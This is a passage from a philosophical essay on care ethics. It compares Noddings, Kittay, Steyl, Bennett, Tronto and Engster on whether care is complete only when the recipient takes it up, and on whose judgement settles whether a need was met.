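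In 1999 she asked for something more modest. The donor has to find out whether caring-about has led to caring-for, which someone else can do. He needs to know whether the aid worker listens to the families she feeds, and whether they feel that she does. He can't learn this from a tally of sacks delivered, but he could learn it from someone who visited the families and talked to them, and one visitor can report to thousands of donors. Noddings doesn't spell out this division of labour, but without something like it her demand would rule out most giving to strangers.

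### Coincidence and pretence

A carer who can see the response may still misread it. Bennett complains that Noddings admits so many kinds of response that it is unclear what she would rule out. Suppose a boy starts working hard at history after his teacher takes an interest in him. He may be responding to her, or he may have seen a good film about the Romans. Bennett imagines Noddings replying that this hardly matters, since the teacher has contributed to a setting in which the boy is happy. Bennett isn't satisfied, because the teacher can't improve her caring by studying a response that could mean almost anything.

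The objection works better against some responses than others. A student's general well-being could have many causes, but if he asks about the book his teacher lent him on Tuesday, the loan is probably the cause. Knowing the person well also helps. Noddings would like teachers to stay with the same students for about three years so that they have time to build trust, and a teacher in her third year with a student should be better at telling an unusual burst of interest from an ordinary one.

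Pretence is harder to deal with. Bennett points out that people often spare the feelings of someone who has sincerely tried to care for them. Noddings had considered this, and distinguishes several ways of behaving as though cared for. A very self-centred person may chat away and flourish because he expects everyone to be engrossed in him, without noticing whether the carer is. Someone else may feel that care is missing, give the carer the benefit of the doubt, and respond to what she ought to have meant. Noddings calls this "ethical heroism", and thinks nobody could manage it without having felt cared for by someone. More commonly, she thinks, the cared-for starts looking after the carer and for her sake pretends to feel cared for, a deception that "warps the relation", however generous it is.

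Bennett cites the ethical hero, but his example of sparing someone's feelings sounds more like the last case. Noddings can say that no caring relation exists there, because X has not recognised any caring. That is consistent, but it doesn't help the carer, who sees the same smile whether it is genuine or not. A false smile may sustain her as well as a real one, but it will also lead her to repeat her mistake. So pretence does little to weaken Noddings' argument about worn-out carers, but it considerably weakens her argument that the response guides the next act.

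Noddings quotes a good illustration from the educator John Holt, though she uses it for another purpose. In a lesson with coloured rods, the black rod stood for seven and the blue for nine. The teacher asked Barbara, a capable girl, "What is the blue of the black?" She said seven-ninths. The teacher hesitated. Barbara went red, stared at the teacher instead of the rods, and said nine-sevenths, which is correct. Holt saw nothing to suggest that she knew why. People can read a helper's face in the same way when the helper badly wants the help to have worked.

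Noddings' best protection against this is her rule that the carer never demands a response and leaves the other person free to respond as himself, which makes honesty easier. But even if the volunteer who brings a hot meal demands nothing, the woman receiving it can still see that he hopes for a thank-you.

### Caring that does not get through

Noddings knows that her condition will seem harsh to a carer who has tried hard. If X doesn't feel that I care, she writes, I must sadly admit that the relation isn't one of caring, but I may not have been negligent. X may be paranoid, and there may be no way to reach him, in which case caring "has been only partly actualized." She compares this with teaching, citing Aristotle's idea that one process may be actualised in another, so that teaching is complete only when someone learns. A person whose caring hasn't been received may still say "I care",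 which Noddings treats as shorthand for being prepared to care.

Bennett quotes the phrase "partly actualized", and yet concludes that for Noddings there either is care or there isn't. This seems unfair to her. Partly actualised caring is something between the two, and she also writes of "half-caring" relations and of relations that are not "fully caring". Her distinction takes away much of the paradox, because a devoted nurse can deserve full credit for her efforts even if no caring relation came of them. (It doesn't settle whether the nurse's actions count as care, which is the point at issue in the wider recognition claim that Kittay also defends.)

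"Partly actualized" is too coarse, though, to describe how well things went. Noddings has two conditions, each of which either holds or doesn't, and neither concerns the need. Two men with paranoid illnesses, for example, might each be convinced that the nurse who brings his soup is spying on him. One sends the soup away, while the other eats it every day and gains weight but still believes she is a spy. Noddings would have to describe both nurses' caring in the same words, although only one of the men was fed.

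## Whether care that is not taken up is still care

A nurse whose patient leaves his soup untouched might say that she cared for him but he wouldn't accept it. Kittay would say that the nurse hasn't cared for him yet, and would mean it literally. Kittay thinks "care", in its full moral sense, is like "cure", which doesn't apply while the patient is still ill.

Kittay came to this view partly through her daughter Sesha, who has significant disabilities and depends almost totally on other people. According to Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*, a summary of a podcast interview with Kittay, she loved working in the philosophy of language until she went to a conference on what people then called mental retardation. The philosophers there seemed to her to know nothing about it, and she began to write about Sesha. Her argument about care draws on both interests. It starts from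 how certain verbs work and ends with what a carer may claim to have done for someone like Sesha.

### Tasks and achievements

Kittay borrows Gilbert Ryle's distinction between task words and achievement words from *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Task words, such as "hunt", "treat" and "travel", describe what someone is doing. Achievement words, such as "find", "cure", "solve" and "score", apply only if something beyond the activity is also true. A man can search for his keys without finding them, and if he says he has found them but is holding his wife's, he is wrong, however thoroughly he searched.

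As Bennett explains the distinction, a man who searches for his keys and finds them has done one thing with a certain result, not two things. This is why some adverbs fit only the task. "Assiduously", for example, can describe his searching but not his finding. Ryle also noticed that people can usually say what they are trying to do without research, but may need research to say whether they have done it.

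In a note to Kittay's *The Completion of Care* (2014), she quotes Ryle's remark that a runner who wins must not only run, because his rivals must also reach the tape after him. So whether he has won depends partly on other people. Kittay thinks the same is true of a carer, and her argument goes roughly like this:

1. An achievement word applies only if some state of affairs holds beyond what the agent does.
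2. "Care", in the full moral sense, is an achievement word.
3. When the recipient is a person, the state of affairs in question is that she takes up the action as care.
4. So an action that she doesn't take up is "not yet care", whatever the carer intended.

The critics discussed here doubt that "care" works like "cure", and some also doubt that the recipient's acceptance is the result that matters. None of them objects to Ryle's distinction, and the conclusion follows if the premises are true.

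### Vinegar

In Kittay's best-known example, someone sees a parched houseplant and pours a glass of clear liquid on it, not knowing that the liquid is vinegar. Kittay expects most people to agree that "despite my good intentions, I have failed to care for it." The example comes from an article she published in 2011, quoted in Steyl's doctoral thesis, *Towards an Aristotelian Theory of Care* (2019), which Tronto helped to supervise.

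Most people would probably agree, but the example supports less of the argument than it seems to. It suggests that good intentions aren't enough and that something has to go right for the recipient. It doesn't suggest that the recipient has to take the action as care, because a plant needs the right liquid but doesn't take even plain water as care.

Kittay deals with this by letting uptake vary with what receives the care. A broken table, a plant and a person differ in what they can do with care. A person has a point of view, so care for her must aim at her flourishing for her own sake, and she has to accept the care. That may be true, but Kittay needs a reason for it other than the plant example.

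Ordinary English gives her view mixed support. "I've taken care of the electricity bill" is false if the bill is still unpaid, so "care" implies a result in that phrase. Ryle's observation about adverbs counts against her view, since a nurse can care for a man assiduously but can't assiduously cure him. People also complain that a hospital cared for their mother badly, but not that it cured her badly.

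Kittay knows that the everyday word is looser, and she writes CARE in capitals for the moral concept and in lower case for the ordinary word. She denies that she is stipulating a new meaning and says she is isolating a strong intuition that many people share. Bennett replies that she is stipulating, because she counts only successful care as care. He seems to be right, since people readily talk about bad care. But a philosopher may narrow a word's meaning for a good reason, as Kittay does.

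### Why Kittay wants the stricter word

In 2016 she told Potma, in *The completion of care as taking up of another's actions as care*, that she was trying to answer criticisms of care from disabled people. The central task was to distinguish care from maternalism, in which the carer knows what is good for the other person. If everything that a devoted parent or nurse does in good faith counts as care, a disabled woman who objects to it can look as though she is objecting to kindness. On Kittay's definition, her objection means that the care hasn't happened yet. (Whether the definition really protects her is another matter; Engster (2026), in *Does Care Need Completing?*, argues that it does not do so effectively.)

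Kittay prefers to say that recipients take care up, because "receiving" makes them sound passive. She told Potma that an unconscious person can't consciously take up care, but that the person's body can. Presumably she means things like a wound closing under a clean dressing. A conscious recipient has to endorse "in some way" what the carer is doing.

The person cared for need not endorse the care in words. Kittay describes how Sesha's caregiver Peggy was trying to get her to do exercises that a therapist had said she needed. Sesha took no interest, and Peggy couldn't tell why until she followed Sesha's eyes and saw her watching a leaf fall. Kittay tells the story to show that good carers take the perspective of the particular person as far as they can. But Sesha presumably still needed the exercises. If Peggy had gently moved her legs while she watched the leaf, her body might have benefited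 just as an unconscious patient's would. On Kittay's account, that benefit doesn't seem to be enough to count as care, because Sesha was awake.

Small children raise a similar problem, because they can't endorse an injection while they are screaming at it. Kittay says that parents think, "they will thank me later", and adds that if the children don't, "maybe what you did wasn't care." Noddings distrusts teachers who tell their pupils that they'll be grateful some day. Kittay lets parents make the same prediction but makes care depend on whether it comes true, so a parent might not know for twenty years whether getting her son the injection was care.

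That sounds absurd, but it may not be a serious objection. With many achievement words, people have to wait to find out whether the word applies. A runner who finishes first in his heat, for example, may not know that he has won until the last heat is over. A child who dies at six, before he could thank anyone, is a harder case. Kittay could say that his body took up the care, but he was conscious, and her rule for conscious people requires endorsement.

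The recognition claim, which Bennett states as an "if and only if", fits this only loosely. An unconscious man can't recognise care, although Kittay allows that his body can take it up. The "if" half, which makes the recipient's recognition sufficient, is also too generous. It implies that a confidence trickster who brings an old widow cakes every week until she changes her will has cared for her, provided she thinks so. Steyl makes a related point about teaching: a teacher who pretends to care can meet a need that she couldn't otherwise meet, since the pupil only needs to believe that she cares. Kittay would presumably exclude the trickster because he isn't aiming at the widow's flourishing. The half she really defends is the "only if" half, that there is no care without uptake.

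### A duty to receive care graciously

If the carer's success depends on the recipient, the recipient has some power over the carer. Kittay argues in *The Completion of Care* that people therefore have a moral obligation to receive care graciously when someone offers it in good faith and with the necessary competence.

The reasoning seems to be that a person who refuses competent help out of spite or pride also prevents the helper from doing what she set out to do, much as refusing an outstretched hand prevents a handshake. Without the condition about competence, the person with the vinegar would be entitled to a gracious reception, at least from a recipient who could talk, and without the condition about good faith, so would the trickster.

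It's less clear how the duty to receive care graciously fits with Kittay's reason for requiring uptake. She wants the recipient's own verdict, so that carers can't decide on their own that they have cared. But a recipient who feels obliged to be gracious may give the verdict the carer would like to hear. In the earlier example, a volunteer picks up the spoon of a woman who prefers to feed herself. He means well and doesn't spill anything, so he may meet both conditions. If receiving his help graciously means letting him continue, Kittay's duty works against her test.

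The duty makes more sense if it covers only the manner of the response. The woman could then owe him some patience and a civil tone, and still say that she'd rather hold the spoon herself. She could reject the help as long as she didn't mean to hurt him. This would let her judge the help honestly, though many people find it hard to be both frank and gracious to someone they depend on.

### Two injured dogs

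The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues against making success a requirement of care, using an example that both Steyl and Bennett quote. Two people each find an injured dog and set off by car for the nearest vet. One arrives in time, and the dog recovers. The other gets stuck in traffic and arrives five minutes too late. Collins grants that the first driver did a lot more good, but suggests that this shouldn't affect the moral assessment of what each of them did.

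Steyl thinks it would be odd to call the first driver's action caring and the second's not, when only luck separates them. On his own account, an action is caring if its immediate aim is to meet a need that bears on the recipient's flourishing. A nurse who gives a patient his medication has cared for him whether or not he recovers. Steyl also cites a scene from Karen Hesse's novel *Out of the Dust*, where a girl with badly burned hands fumbles with a pitcher as she tries to give water to her mother, who is also burned. He considers this caring even if the mother stays thirsty.

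The argument from luck is weaker than it looks. If two surgeons perform the same operation equally well and only one patient gets better, only one surgeon has cured anybody. Nobody finds that odd, because "cure" is an achievement word, one that applies only when the effort succeeds, and success can depend on luck. So describing the two drivers differently is odd only if "care" is not an achievement word, and Kittay and Steyl disagree about whether it is.

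The examples also don't quite address Kittay's view. They show that someone can care without meeting the need, but when the one cared for is a person, Kittay requires uptake, and the girl's mother may well take the fumbling as care while remaining thirsty. Bennett makes this complaint about Steyl's reading, arguing that for Kittay, meeting needs is only a means to the flourishing of the person who has them. Steyl's reading is understandable, though, because Kittay offered the plant with vinegar in its pot as an example of failing to care, and that plant has an unmet need.

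Steyl has a better argument, which is that people lose sight of useful distinctions when they refuse to call a failed attempt care. He would keep success as one category among several. *Good* care is what a carer gives when she acts as she ought to, even if bad luck spoils the result. *Ideal* care also meets the need. *Wise* care comes from someone who is good at choosing means, who would remember that she had been cooking with vinegar and sniff the glass before watering the plant. Whether she is at fault for the dead plant depends on whether she had reason to suspect the glass.

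Steyl complains that Kittay asks none of this about the person who poured the vinegar, including what that person could do better next time. If the episode isn't care, it's easy to stop looking at it. The complaint is a little hard on Kittay, who clearly expects carers to learn from failure. In a passage that Bennett quotes, she says that when one approach fails, "the skillful caregiver shifts." But Steyl is right that someone has to sort the careless failures from the unlucky ones, and Kittay's definition puts both outside care.

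The same problem comes up when the recipient has a real grievance. An inspector who finds that nursing home staff have been forcing food on residents wants to hold them to the standards of care, and it helps if she can call what they did very bad care. Kittay's verdict, that it wasn't care at all, sounds more severe, but it leaves her without the most natural description of what the staff were supposed to be doing.

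### Failed attempts that people value

Bennett objects to Kittay's argument from the plant because people, unlike plants, can be affected by a carer's intentions. A person can see that someone is trying to look after her, know that the attempt will fail, and still be glad of it. Kittay says so herself, and adds that feeling another person's desire to care for us can sometimes contribute to our flourishing.

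Bennett concludes that Kittay's argument from shared intuition "evaporates". It does lose its support for the case of people, but this doesn't give him a counterexample. Suppose a man makes his sick wife a soup so salty that she can't eat it. She goes hungry but is touched. She has recognised his action as caring, so he seems to pass Kittay's test. To refute Kittay, Bennett needs a case in which someone plainly cared for a person who never took it as care. The nurse whose patient believes that she is a spy is a better candidate, and most people would probably say that she cared for him.

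Bennett also criticizes the comparison with medicine. He says that caring for someone is like treating a patient, but that caring has no further achievement corresponding to a cure. He gives the example of a man in a coma who develops pneumonia, which doctors treat and cure without his knowing. This shows that a cure doesn't depend on the patient's awareness, but it isn't much of a problem for Kittay, who can say that the man's lungs took up the treatment.

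He also argues that medical treatment is meant to become unnecessary, while care has no end point. He quotes the care theorist Marian Barnes, who writes that people don't "stop caring" unless there is a fracture too great to overcome. A nurse may have met every need by the end of her shift, but she keeps an eye on the patient in case new ones arise.

This is true of caring for someone over months or years, but Kittay's claim is about actions, and an action such as bringing supper does end. Some achievements are also ongoing. A woman who keeps a secret for thirty years achieves something throughout that time, but only as long as she tells no one. Keeping a bedridden man free of sores also has no natural end point, and it depends every day on the state of his skin as well as on the nurse's efforts. So the lack of an end point doesn't show that "care" can't be an achievement word.

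Bennett is more convincing when he says that care comes in degrees. He distinguishes care, good care and optimal care, where optimal care is the best possible in the circumstances. He prefers "optimal" to Steyl's "ideal" because it doesn't suggest an essence of care that everyone is aiming at. He also thinks that Steyl's talk of success pushes us back towards a binary view of care. He leaves how to assess the degrees for another occasion, though he remarks that the minimum is easier to state for a nurse than for a parent.

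Bennett explains "optimal" to mean both that the carer has done all she can and that the outcome is the best possible as things stand. The driver in the traffic jam may have done everything he could, so Bennett might have to say, accurately, that the dog received optimal care even though it died. Steyl's labels are cruder, but they separate the carer's conduct from what happened to the recipient. It seems best to grade the two separately, since a patient can get slightly worse despite excellent nursing or improve despite clumsy nursing.

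### A word, blame, or unfinished work

The dispute is partly about how to use the word "care". Steyl comes close to saying this in a footnote, where he doubts whether Collins's dogs count against Kittay. Collins is attacking the idea that unsuccessful actions have no moral value, while Steyl takes Kittay to be making a claim about how we use the word. Even if Kittay and her critics agreed on everything else about the plant case, including what was in the glass, what the person intended, whether she should have sniffed it, and what the plant needs now, they would still disagree about whether to say that she had cared for it.

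Chadha-Sridhar (2023), in *Care as a Thick Ethical Concept*, proposes dividing the question in a way that removes much of the disagreement. A thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling someone honest praises her, but it also reports that she tends to tell the truth, which calling her good does not. Chadha-Sridhar thinks care is a thick concept too. To describe an action as caring, it's enough that the person intended to meet someone's need at least partly. Whether the care was completed, in Kittay's sense, matters only when we evaluate the action.

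She imagines three people who set out to meet a fourth person's needs. One succeeds, one fails, and one does harm. She would say that the first cared better than the second, and the second better than the third. She also accepts that some caring deserves condemnation, such as that of doctors who patch up the perpetrators of a genocide so that they can go on killing. This matches the way people talk about hospitals. It also makes the title of carer less valuable, since a person can have it without having done anything to be proud of.

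The two sides don't disagree about blame either. Kittay doesn't blame a carer whose help the recipient refuses. In a 2012 essay that Bennett quotes in a note, she says that someone who fails to care only because the other person doesn't take up the care may deserve praise for altruism, heroism or good-heartedness, but that we can't praise them morally *as a carer*.

This is a real concession, but it praises the nurse for the wrong thing. Suppose she noticed her patient was losing weight, found out which soups he used to like, tasted one to show that it was safe, and left it where he could reach it without having to look at her. He still sent it away. Calling her good-hearted praises her motives, and a good-hearted visitor with no idea what to do would have earned the same compliment. But the nurse also did her job skilfully. Steyl warns against "exporting failure to some other moral concept",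 and this concession moves her skill out of the concept of care along with the failure. On this point, his argument is stronger.

In practice, the most important question in this dispute is what the helper must still do. On Kittay's "not yet" view, if the soup comes back uneaten, the nurse hasn't finished, and she may try again tomorrow with a sealed carton. Kittay's critics can agree, since Steyl would say that the patient's need remains unmet, and Bennett that a carer goes on attending anyway. Nobody in this debate thinks the nurse may record the patient as cared for and forget about him.

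Kittay and Steyl also describe the nurse's position differently when she gets no response, which is not the same as a refusal. If she leaves the soup and goes off duty, the patient may eat it with pleasure without her knowing. On Kittay's view, she then doesn't know whether she has cared for him, while on Steyl's she knows that she has but not whether it did any good. Both views leave her equally ignorant of the outcome, for the reason Ryle gave. She can say what she was trying to do without any research, but she needs research to say what came of it.

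So she should do what she reasonably can to find out, whichever vocabulary she uses. Asking the day nurse would be enough. She shouldn't keep asking indefinitely, because the recipient may want her to go away, and repeated calls to ask whether the help was any good can become a burden. If she can't find out, she should leave the result blank rather than infer it from her good intentions. The stricter sense of "care" has the practical advantage of requiring someone to check. When a charity reports having "cared for" four thousand families, Steyl's sense tells donors only what it tried to do, while Kittay's would require someone to have visited the families.

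Looking back is worthwhile mainly because some failures can still be reversed. The person who poured the vinegar can be blameless, and can even have cared for the plant in Steyl's sense, but the roots will keep burning. If she comes back that evening and notices the smell, she may still have time to flush the pot with water.

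## Whose judgement decides whether the need was met

Anyone who smells the vinegar can tell that the plant needs rinsing, but a person has her own opinion about whether her needs are met, and others may disagree with it. A woman may say she is managing well at home while her daughter says she isn't, and a visiting nurse may disagree with both of them. Either one person's opinion has to count for more than the others', or there has to be a standard by which any of them could be mistaken.

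### The recipient's own verdict

The obvious person to ask whether the need was met is the one who got the help. In *Creating Caring Institutions*, Tronto lists seven warning signs that an institution is not caring well, and two of them are about not really asking that person.

One problem with letting the institution judge is that it takes needs as given. A home that has decided its residents need warmth, safety and three meals a day will check for those things and find them. Tronto thinks an agency that presumes needs are fixed is likely to be mistaken, and to do harm when it tries to meet them. Needs change as a person ages, as medicine develops new treatments, and as society widens its idea of what people should have, so last year's assessment may no longer be right.

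Another is that the institution excludes recipients from judging the care because they lack expertise. Staff often assume that people who depend on them are incompetent, and Tronto mentions people in wheelchairs whom others talk to like children. Where experts arrange the care and less skilled workers carry it out, she says the person cared for has virtually no say. If a resident makes a suggestion or complaint, staff are likely to treat it as resistance or obstruction, when it should count as evidence about the care.

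Tronto distrusts satisfaction surveys, even though they collect patients' own opinions. Managers of public services have borrowed them from business, along with the idea of a customer who is rational, autonomous, able to choose and well informed, which someone in a hospital bed may not be. A man who has never had a hip replaced doesn't know how much pain is usual on the third day, so he may rate good nursing badly or poor nursing well. Tronto also objects that only patients are allowed to fill in the nursing questionnaires she discusses, although a relative's view might be as useful, or more so.

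She makes a related complaint about competition, which often comes with the surveys. Competition may push providers to outdo each other, but it shows only that one is better than another. If all three agencies in a town deliver the dinners cold, one will still rank first. Customers also cannot count on a fourth agency opening, because care work is labour-intensive and brings low returns.

Tronto criticises institutions for treating care recipients as inexpert, but she also doubts whether recipients know enough to rate the care they get. These positions are compatible because asking for someone's judgement is different from asking for a score. A patient who would rather have had a bath than the physiotherapy cannot say so on a form with five boxes from "very poor" to "very good". When recipients are badly informed, Tronto wants to give them more to judge with, including information and other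 people's judgements. She also thinks we would want to share the pleasures and frustrations of being cared for with people who would understand them.

Better information won't always be enough. Tronto acknowledges that the needs less advantaged people express may be manipulated or distorted. A woman whose family has told her for years that she is a burden may ask for very little and be sincerely pleased when she gets it.

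### Relatives, helpers and a place to disagree

Someone who knows the recipient can fill in what an outsider would miss. Tronto describes an aged mother, very frail with osteoporosis, who refuses to go into an institution because those nearby don't allow pets and her life would be greatly diminished without her dog. Her daughter knows about the dog, while a doctor who assessed her for an hour would probably notice only her brittle bones and a flight of stairs.

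But the daughter has a stake in the answer. She will get the phone call if her mother falls, and she would worry less if her mother moved. She could honestly mistake her own relief for her mother's good. Her evidence is most useful when it adds to what her mother says, for instance by explaining why the dog matters so much, and least useful when the home accepts it in place of her mother's own account.

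The helper's opinion has a similar weakness. Tronto accepts that some needs take professional expertise to determine, and a nurse with a stethoscope knows more about a chest infection than the patient does. A helper also knows what she tried first and why she gave it up. However, professionals may have their own agendas, and Tronto names *paternalism* as a standing danger of care. In her usage, it means that care-givers assume they know better than the recipients what the recipients need. She pairs it with *parochialism*, in which carers come to prefer recipients who are closer to them. Neither carer is well placed to judge her own work, because the paternalist has already decided what the recipient needs and the parochial carer will probably notice progress sooner in the people she likes.

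Sometimes no witness is clearly reliable. Tronto imagines the manager of a home-help firm who hears that an aide may have taken a small amount of money from a frail client's dresser. The aide may have taken it, or the client may be forgetful and anxious about money, and nobody else was in the room. Aides are poorly paid and hard to find. Tronto asks how the manager should resolve this if she can't find out the truth, and doesn't claim to have a method for finding it.

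Tronto claims that no caring institution in a democratic society, including the family, can function well without "an explicit locus for the needs-interpretation struggle". She means a recognised space where people can dispute what somebody needs and who should provide it. In a nursing home, this might be a monthly meeting of residents, relatives and night staff with the power to change the bedtime. A suggestions box wouldn't be enough, since nobody has to answer it. Anyone investigating an institution should also ask how it evaluates the reception and effectiveness of its care. Tronto adds that institutions would have to flatten their hierarchies, and that this is "more easily said than done".

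Such a meeting can make progress without establishing who was right. The client, the aide and the manager couldn't find out what happened to the money on the dresser, but they might agree on a locked drawer. At the assisted-living home, people could meet to discuss whether the rule about pets is worth what others lose by staying away because of it.

Still, Tronto concedes that a commitment to settling needs through discussion doesn't guarantee that the process will work. A deeper problem is that residents, relatives and staff could all agree that five o'clock is a good bedtime and presumably still be wrong, especially if the residents have learned to expect little. Explaining what they were wrong about requires a standard that doesn't depend on their agreement.

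### Engster's case against endorsement

The political theorist Daniel Engster defends such a standard in *Does Care Need Completing?* Feminist and disability theorists have long worried that care is inherently paternalistic, and Kittay meant her requirement of uptake to answer that worry. If good care requires the recipient's endorsement, explicit or implicit, then by definition it can't be paternalistic. Engster argues that this requirement doesn't reliably distinguish good care from bad, or even protect people effectively against paternalistic abuse.

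Some cases support the first charge. The residents who are content with a five o'clock bedtime endorse care that isn't good. Conversely, a man in the early stages of dementia may never forgive his son for disconnecting the gas stove, though the father had twice left it on overnight. The son asked him first, looked for alternatives and bought him an electric kettle. If the father resents it until he dies, then on Kittay's view disconnecting the stove was never care.

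The charge about abuse is more surprising, because requiring the recipient's agreement seems to protect her. One weakness is that the agreement can be implicit. When a recipient can't say whether she endorses something, somebody has to judge from her face or posture, and that is usually the carer, whose own judgement the requirement was meant to check.

Another weakness is that a child may not judge her parents' choices until decades later. Kittay's *The Completion of Care* cites Ellen Feder's study of parents whose children had atypical genitalia, published in a collection on the surgical shaping of children. An adult who resents an operation that her parents chose for her in infancy can say that it wasn't care, and Kittay's definition would support her. But she needed somebody to stop the operation, and her judgement comes too late for that.

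### Darwall on what a carer should want

Instead of endorsement, Engster defends an objective standard based on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's theory of rational care. In *Welfare and Rational Care*, Darwall (2002) argues that what is good for a person is what one ought to want for her, for her own sake, insofar as one cares for her.

Darwall thinks that the concept of a person's good comes from the concept of caring. Most people would reverse the order, since caring for someone involves wanting what is good for her, and so we seem to need to know what her good is before we can say what caring requires. To avoid going in a circle, Darwall doesn't define caring in terms of welfare. He treats it as a psychological state that we can recognise without a definition, partly by what it explains. We say that a man wants his friend to recover because he cares for her, but never that he cares for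 her because he wants her to recover. If he wished for her welfare without caring for her, he would be frustrated or disappointed if she fared badly, but the wish wouldn't explain why he was sad on her behalf.

The standard is objective in that it doesn't depend on what the recipient or the carer wants. Darwall gives several reasons for separating a person's good from what she values. If they were the same, nobody could sacrifice her own good for something she valued more, except through weakness of will. Parents also provide for their children in ways that will help only after the parents have died and can no longer benefit much from anything.

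Darwall's most useful example here is a depressed man who would rather stay in bed, although he knows that he would enjoy going out with friends and would be better for it. "Sure, that would be better for me," he might say, "but why does that matter?" His position is coherent, and he is right about what would benefit him, but Darwall thinks he is wrong to believe he isn't worth the trouble. Someone who empathises with him imagines feeling as worthless as he feels, while someone who sympathises with him sees that he matters. Darwall thinks the sympathetic point of view is the one from which to work out what is good for him. The reasons to help him remain even if a helper loses interest, because they depend on his being worth caring for, not on whether anyone cares.

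In *Darwall on Rational Care* (2006), Joseph Raz agrees that a life can be good for someone even if they don't think it is, and that it need not consist in getting what they want. He places his own view, Darwall's and Thomas Scanlon's in a family that descends from Aristotle. The idea also appears in care ethics. In *Care Theory and Moral Law*, Engster (2020) quotes a passage from *Caring* in which Noddings says that the carer considers the other person's "objective needs" as well as his point of view and what he expects of her.

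As it stands, Darwall's theory of care would be a poor defence against paternalism, because he separates care from respect. Care concerns a person's welfare, while respect concerns her dignity and what she herself holds good. If a toddler doesn't want his broccoli, a caring parent need only consider whether eating it will upset him, because his will has no independent weight. Once the child has become a competent agent, his wishes count in their own right, and a parent who is still guided only by his good is guilty of "paternalism in the pejorative sense". Darwall also says that even when we rightly think someone's habits are unhealthy, respect is a reason not to put undue pressure on her to change them.

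So Darwall has an argument against paternalism, but it isn't part of his account of care. A volunteer who acted purely from care, in his sense, would give weight to the woman's wish to hold her own spoon only to the extent that being fed was bad for her. Engster amends the theory so that good care includes respect, as well as the attentiveness and responsiveness that care theorists emphasise. Attentiveness and responsiveness presumably matter because someone may know what is good for old people in general without knowing what is good for this woman.

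An objective standard can still be hard to apply. In another of Darwall's examples, a man is happy because he believes his novel has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold only 12. Two friends who care about him and agree on all the facts may disagree about whether this pleasant mistake is good for him. Darwall uses the case to show that "good for him" is a judgement about what people should want. The case also means that a question about the quality of care may have a right answer that no test would reveal. Darwall's theory explains what it is for something to be good for a person, but doesn't list the things that are.

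### What Kittay could reply

Kittay also wants care to serve the recipient's flourishing, so she doesn't have to say that endorsement is enough. In a passage that Bennett quotes, she says that carers must refuse to take part in what they know to be immoral. She can therefore agree that the contented residents are getting poor care if the early bedtime does them no good. This doesn't settle the cases where the care seems good but the recipient won't accept it, such as the father and his stove.

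Her best reply is probably to ask who will apply the objective standard. Somebody has to work out what a person who cared for the father ought to want for him, and in practice it will usually be his carer or the carer's employer. But every sincere paternalist already believes that he wants what anyone who cared would want. Telling him that good care serves the recipient's real welfare won't slow him down. Telling him that he hasn't cared for her until she takes it up as care gives him a reason to ask, and no theory of her welfare entitles him to answer for her. The two friends of the novelist could argue about his welfare for years. (They can't very well ask him, since the question would give the sales figures away.)

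Kittay could add that Engster's own account needs something close to endorsement. If good care includes respect for a competent adult, then feeding a woman who wants to feed herself fails his test as well as hers. They would differ mainly in how they describe the failure. Engster could say that the dinner nourished her but the volunteer treated her disrespectfully, while Kittay would say that the volunteer had not yet cared for her.

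This reply is strong when the recipient is a competent adult, which covers a great deal of ordinary help, but it is much weaker for the depressed man. Suppose a friend calls on him every Saturday and he always sends her away. Kittay can say that the visits aren't yet care, and that he may come to endorse them if he recovers. But if his illness never lifts and so he never endorses them, then on Kittay's view the visits were never care, even though he admitted all along that going out would be better for him.

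He accepts that the friend's company would benefit him but denies that his benefit matters. So it makes a difference whether she asks him "would it help?" or "do you want it?", and a recipient doesn't have the same authority over both questions. If a competent adult doesn't want help, that should normally settle the matter, even when other people think she is making a mistake. She is usually the best witness to whether the help met her need, but she can be wrong, and a relative or an X-ray can show it. Kittay's idea of uptake combines the two questions. An objective standard that includes respect separates them, which seems better, provided that whoever applies it has to ask her first.

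### Four standards applied to four cases

The differences between Tronto, Noddings, Kittay and Engster are clearest in four cases. In the first, the volunteer feeds the woman against her wish. In the second, doctors cure Bennett's patient of pneumonia while he is in a coma. In the third, a neighbour spends an afternoon on a broken boiler but fails to mend it, and its owner thanks him politely but stays cold. In the fourth, a friend sets out with a man's painkillers, is held up by an accident on the road, and arrives after the man has spent the night in pain. None of the four theorists discusses all of these cases, so most of the entries are inferences from their accounts.

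| | Tronto | Noddings | Kittay | Engster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What success requires | The response shows that the need was met | The carer cares, and the recipient recognises it | The recipient takes up the action as care | The help serves her good, and the carer is attentive, responsive and respectful |
| Meal fed against her wish | Partly: she has eaten, but there is a new problem | Yes, if he is really attending to her and she feels it | No | No, because he didn't respect her wish |
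| Pneumonia cured in a coma | Yes | The caring is not completed | Yes, because his body takes it up | Yes, if the cure is good for him |
| Polite thanks for a useless repair | No | Only if she really felt cared for | No, unless his effort did her some good | No, because the house is still cold |
| Painkillers that arrive too late | No | Yes, if he recognises that she cares | Not as relief from the pain | Her conduct may pass, but he got no benefit |

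Noddings gives the most lenient verdict on the meal because she is asking about the relation. The woman may find the volunteer kind and still be annoyed about the spoon. However, a carer who was fully engrossed in her would probably have noticed that she wanted the spoon, so he may fail on his own half of the condition. Kittay's answer depends on whether the visit is judged as a whole or in parts, since the woman can take up the dinner as care and reject the feeding. Kittay and Engster agree in this case, but they might not if the woman had advanced dementia and pushed the spoon away because she no longer knew what it was for. Engster's standard could then allow patient, gentle feeding, since her refusal might not express a settled wish. Kittay would need some sign that the woman endorsed the feeding.

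Noddings differs from the others on the case of the man in the coma. She wouldn't criticise the doctors, but for her the relation has only one side because he can't recognise their concern for him. For Tronto, a doctor who reads the X-ray can judge the result on his behalf.

Engster's "yes" is open to question, because his standard concerns whether the cure was good for the man as a whole, and nobody can tell that from the medical chart. If the man is likely to wake up, anyone who cares for him should want the pneumonia cured. If he will never wake up, people who love him may disagree about whether the cure did him any good. He may also have said in advance that he would not want treatment, in which case respect for him counts against it.

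The boiler example shows that a response consisting only of words can mislead. Tronto's standard gives the right answer as long as somebody also checks the radiator. On Noddings' view, the answer depends on how the owner really feels, which her good manners hide from the neighbour. Engster would expect a responsive neighbour to notice that the owner was smiling but still wearing her coat. The qualification in Kittay's entry matters if the owner lives alone, because an afternoon of company may have met a need that neither of them had mentioned, even though the repair failed.

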